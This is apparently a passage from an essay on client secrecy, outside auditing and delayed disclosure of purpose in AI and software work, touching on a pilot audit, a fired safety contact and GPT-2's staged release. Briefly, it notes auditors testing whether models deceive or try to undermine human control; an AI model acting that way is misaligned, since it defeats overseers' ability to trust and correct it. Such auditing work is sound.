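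The auditors have only just started, so the pilot has no results yet. Even if it goes well, it probably won't uncover a hidden purpose. Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception by models, and Apollo is checking whether models try to undermine human control. Neither is checking whether a customer has lied. To do that, an auditor would need contracts, customer requests and conversations with staff. The missing messages would matter a great deal because people often reveal a project's purpose in passing.

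Auditors also depend on the people who help them inside the company. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later fired him and two other safety employees. An auditor with only one knowledgeable contact can suddenly lose most of its access when that person leaves, whatever the reason.

### Telling people later

Finally, a client could promise at the start to reveal the purpose after a fixed time or event, such as an arrest or the end of a contract. This can't undo harm that has already happened, but clients may behave better if they know the truth will come out. Ismail might learn whether he had helped an army, and engineers could compare the hazards they looked for with the ones that mattered.

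Computer scientists have more experience with delaying the publication of findings. Researchers who discover a software flaw often warn the manufacturer and publish about a month later. Shevlane and Dafoe recall that OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019 because it feared people would use it to produce fake news. Two master's students built and published their own version before the delay ended, partly to show that waiting was futile.

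A purpose is easier to keep secret for a while than a technical method, because no student can rediscover which client ordered a piece of software. The greater danger is that the client never reveals it. A military unit answered reporters' questions about Appen with 720 redacted pages, and Anthropic and OpenAI have set no date for publishing their cryptographic methods. It would be reasonable for them to aim to publish once most of the internet has changed its encryption. For an ordinary contract, the client could give an outside auditor a sealed statement of the purpose on the first day, to be opened on a set date. The client could still lie, but it would have to do so in writing, to somebody who would later compare the statement with what the software had done.
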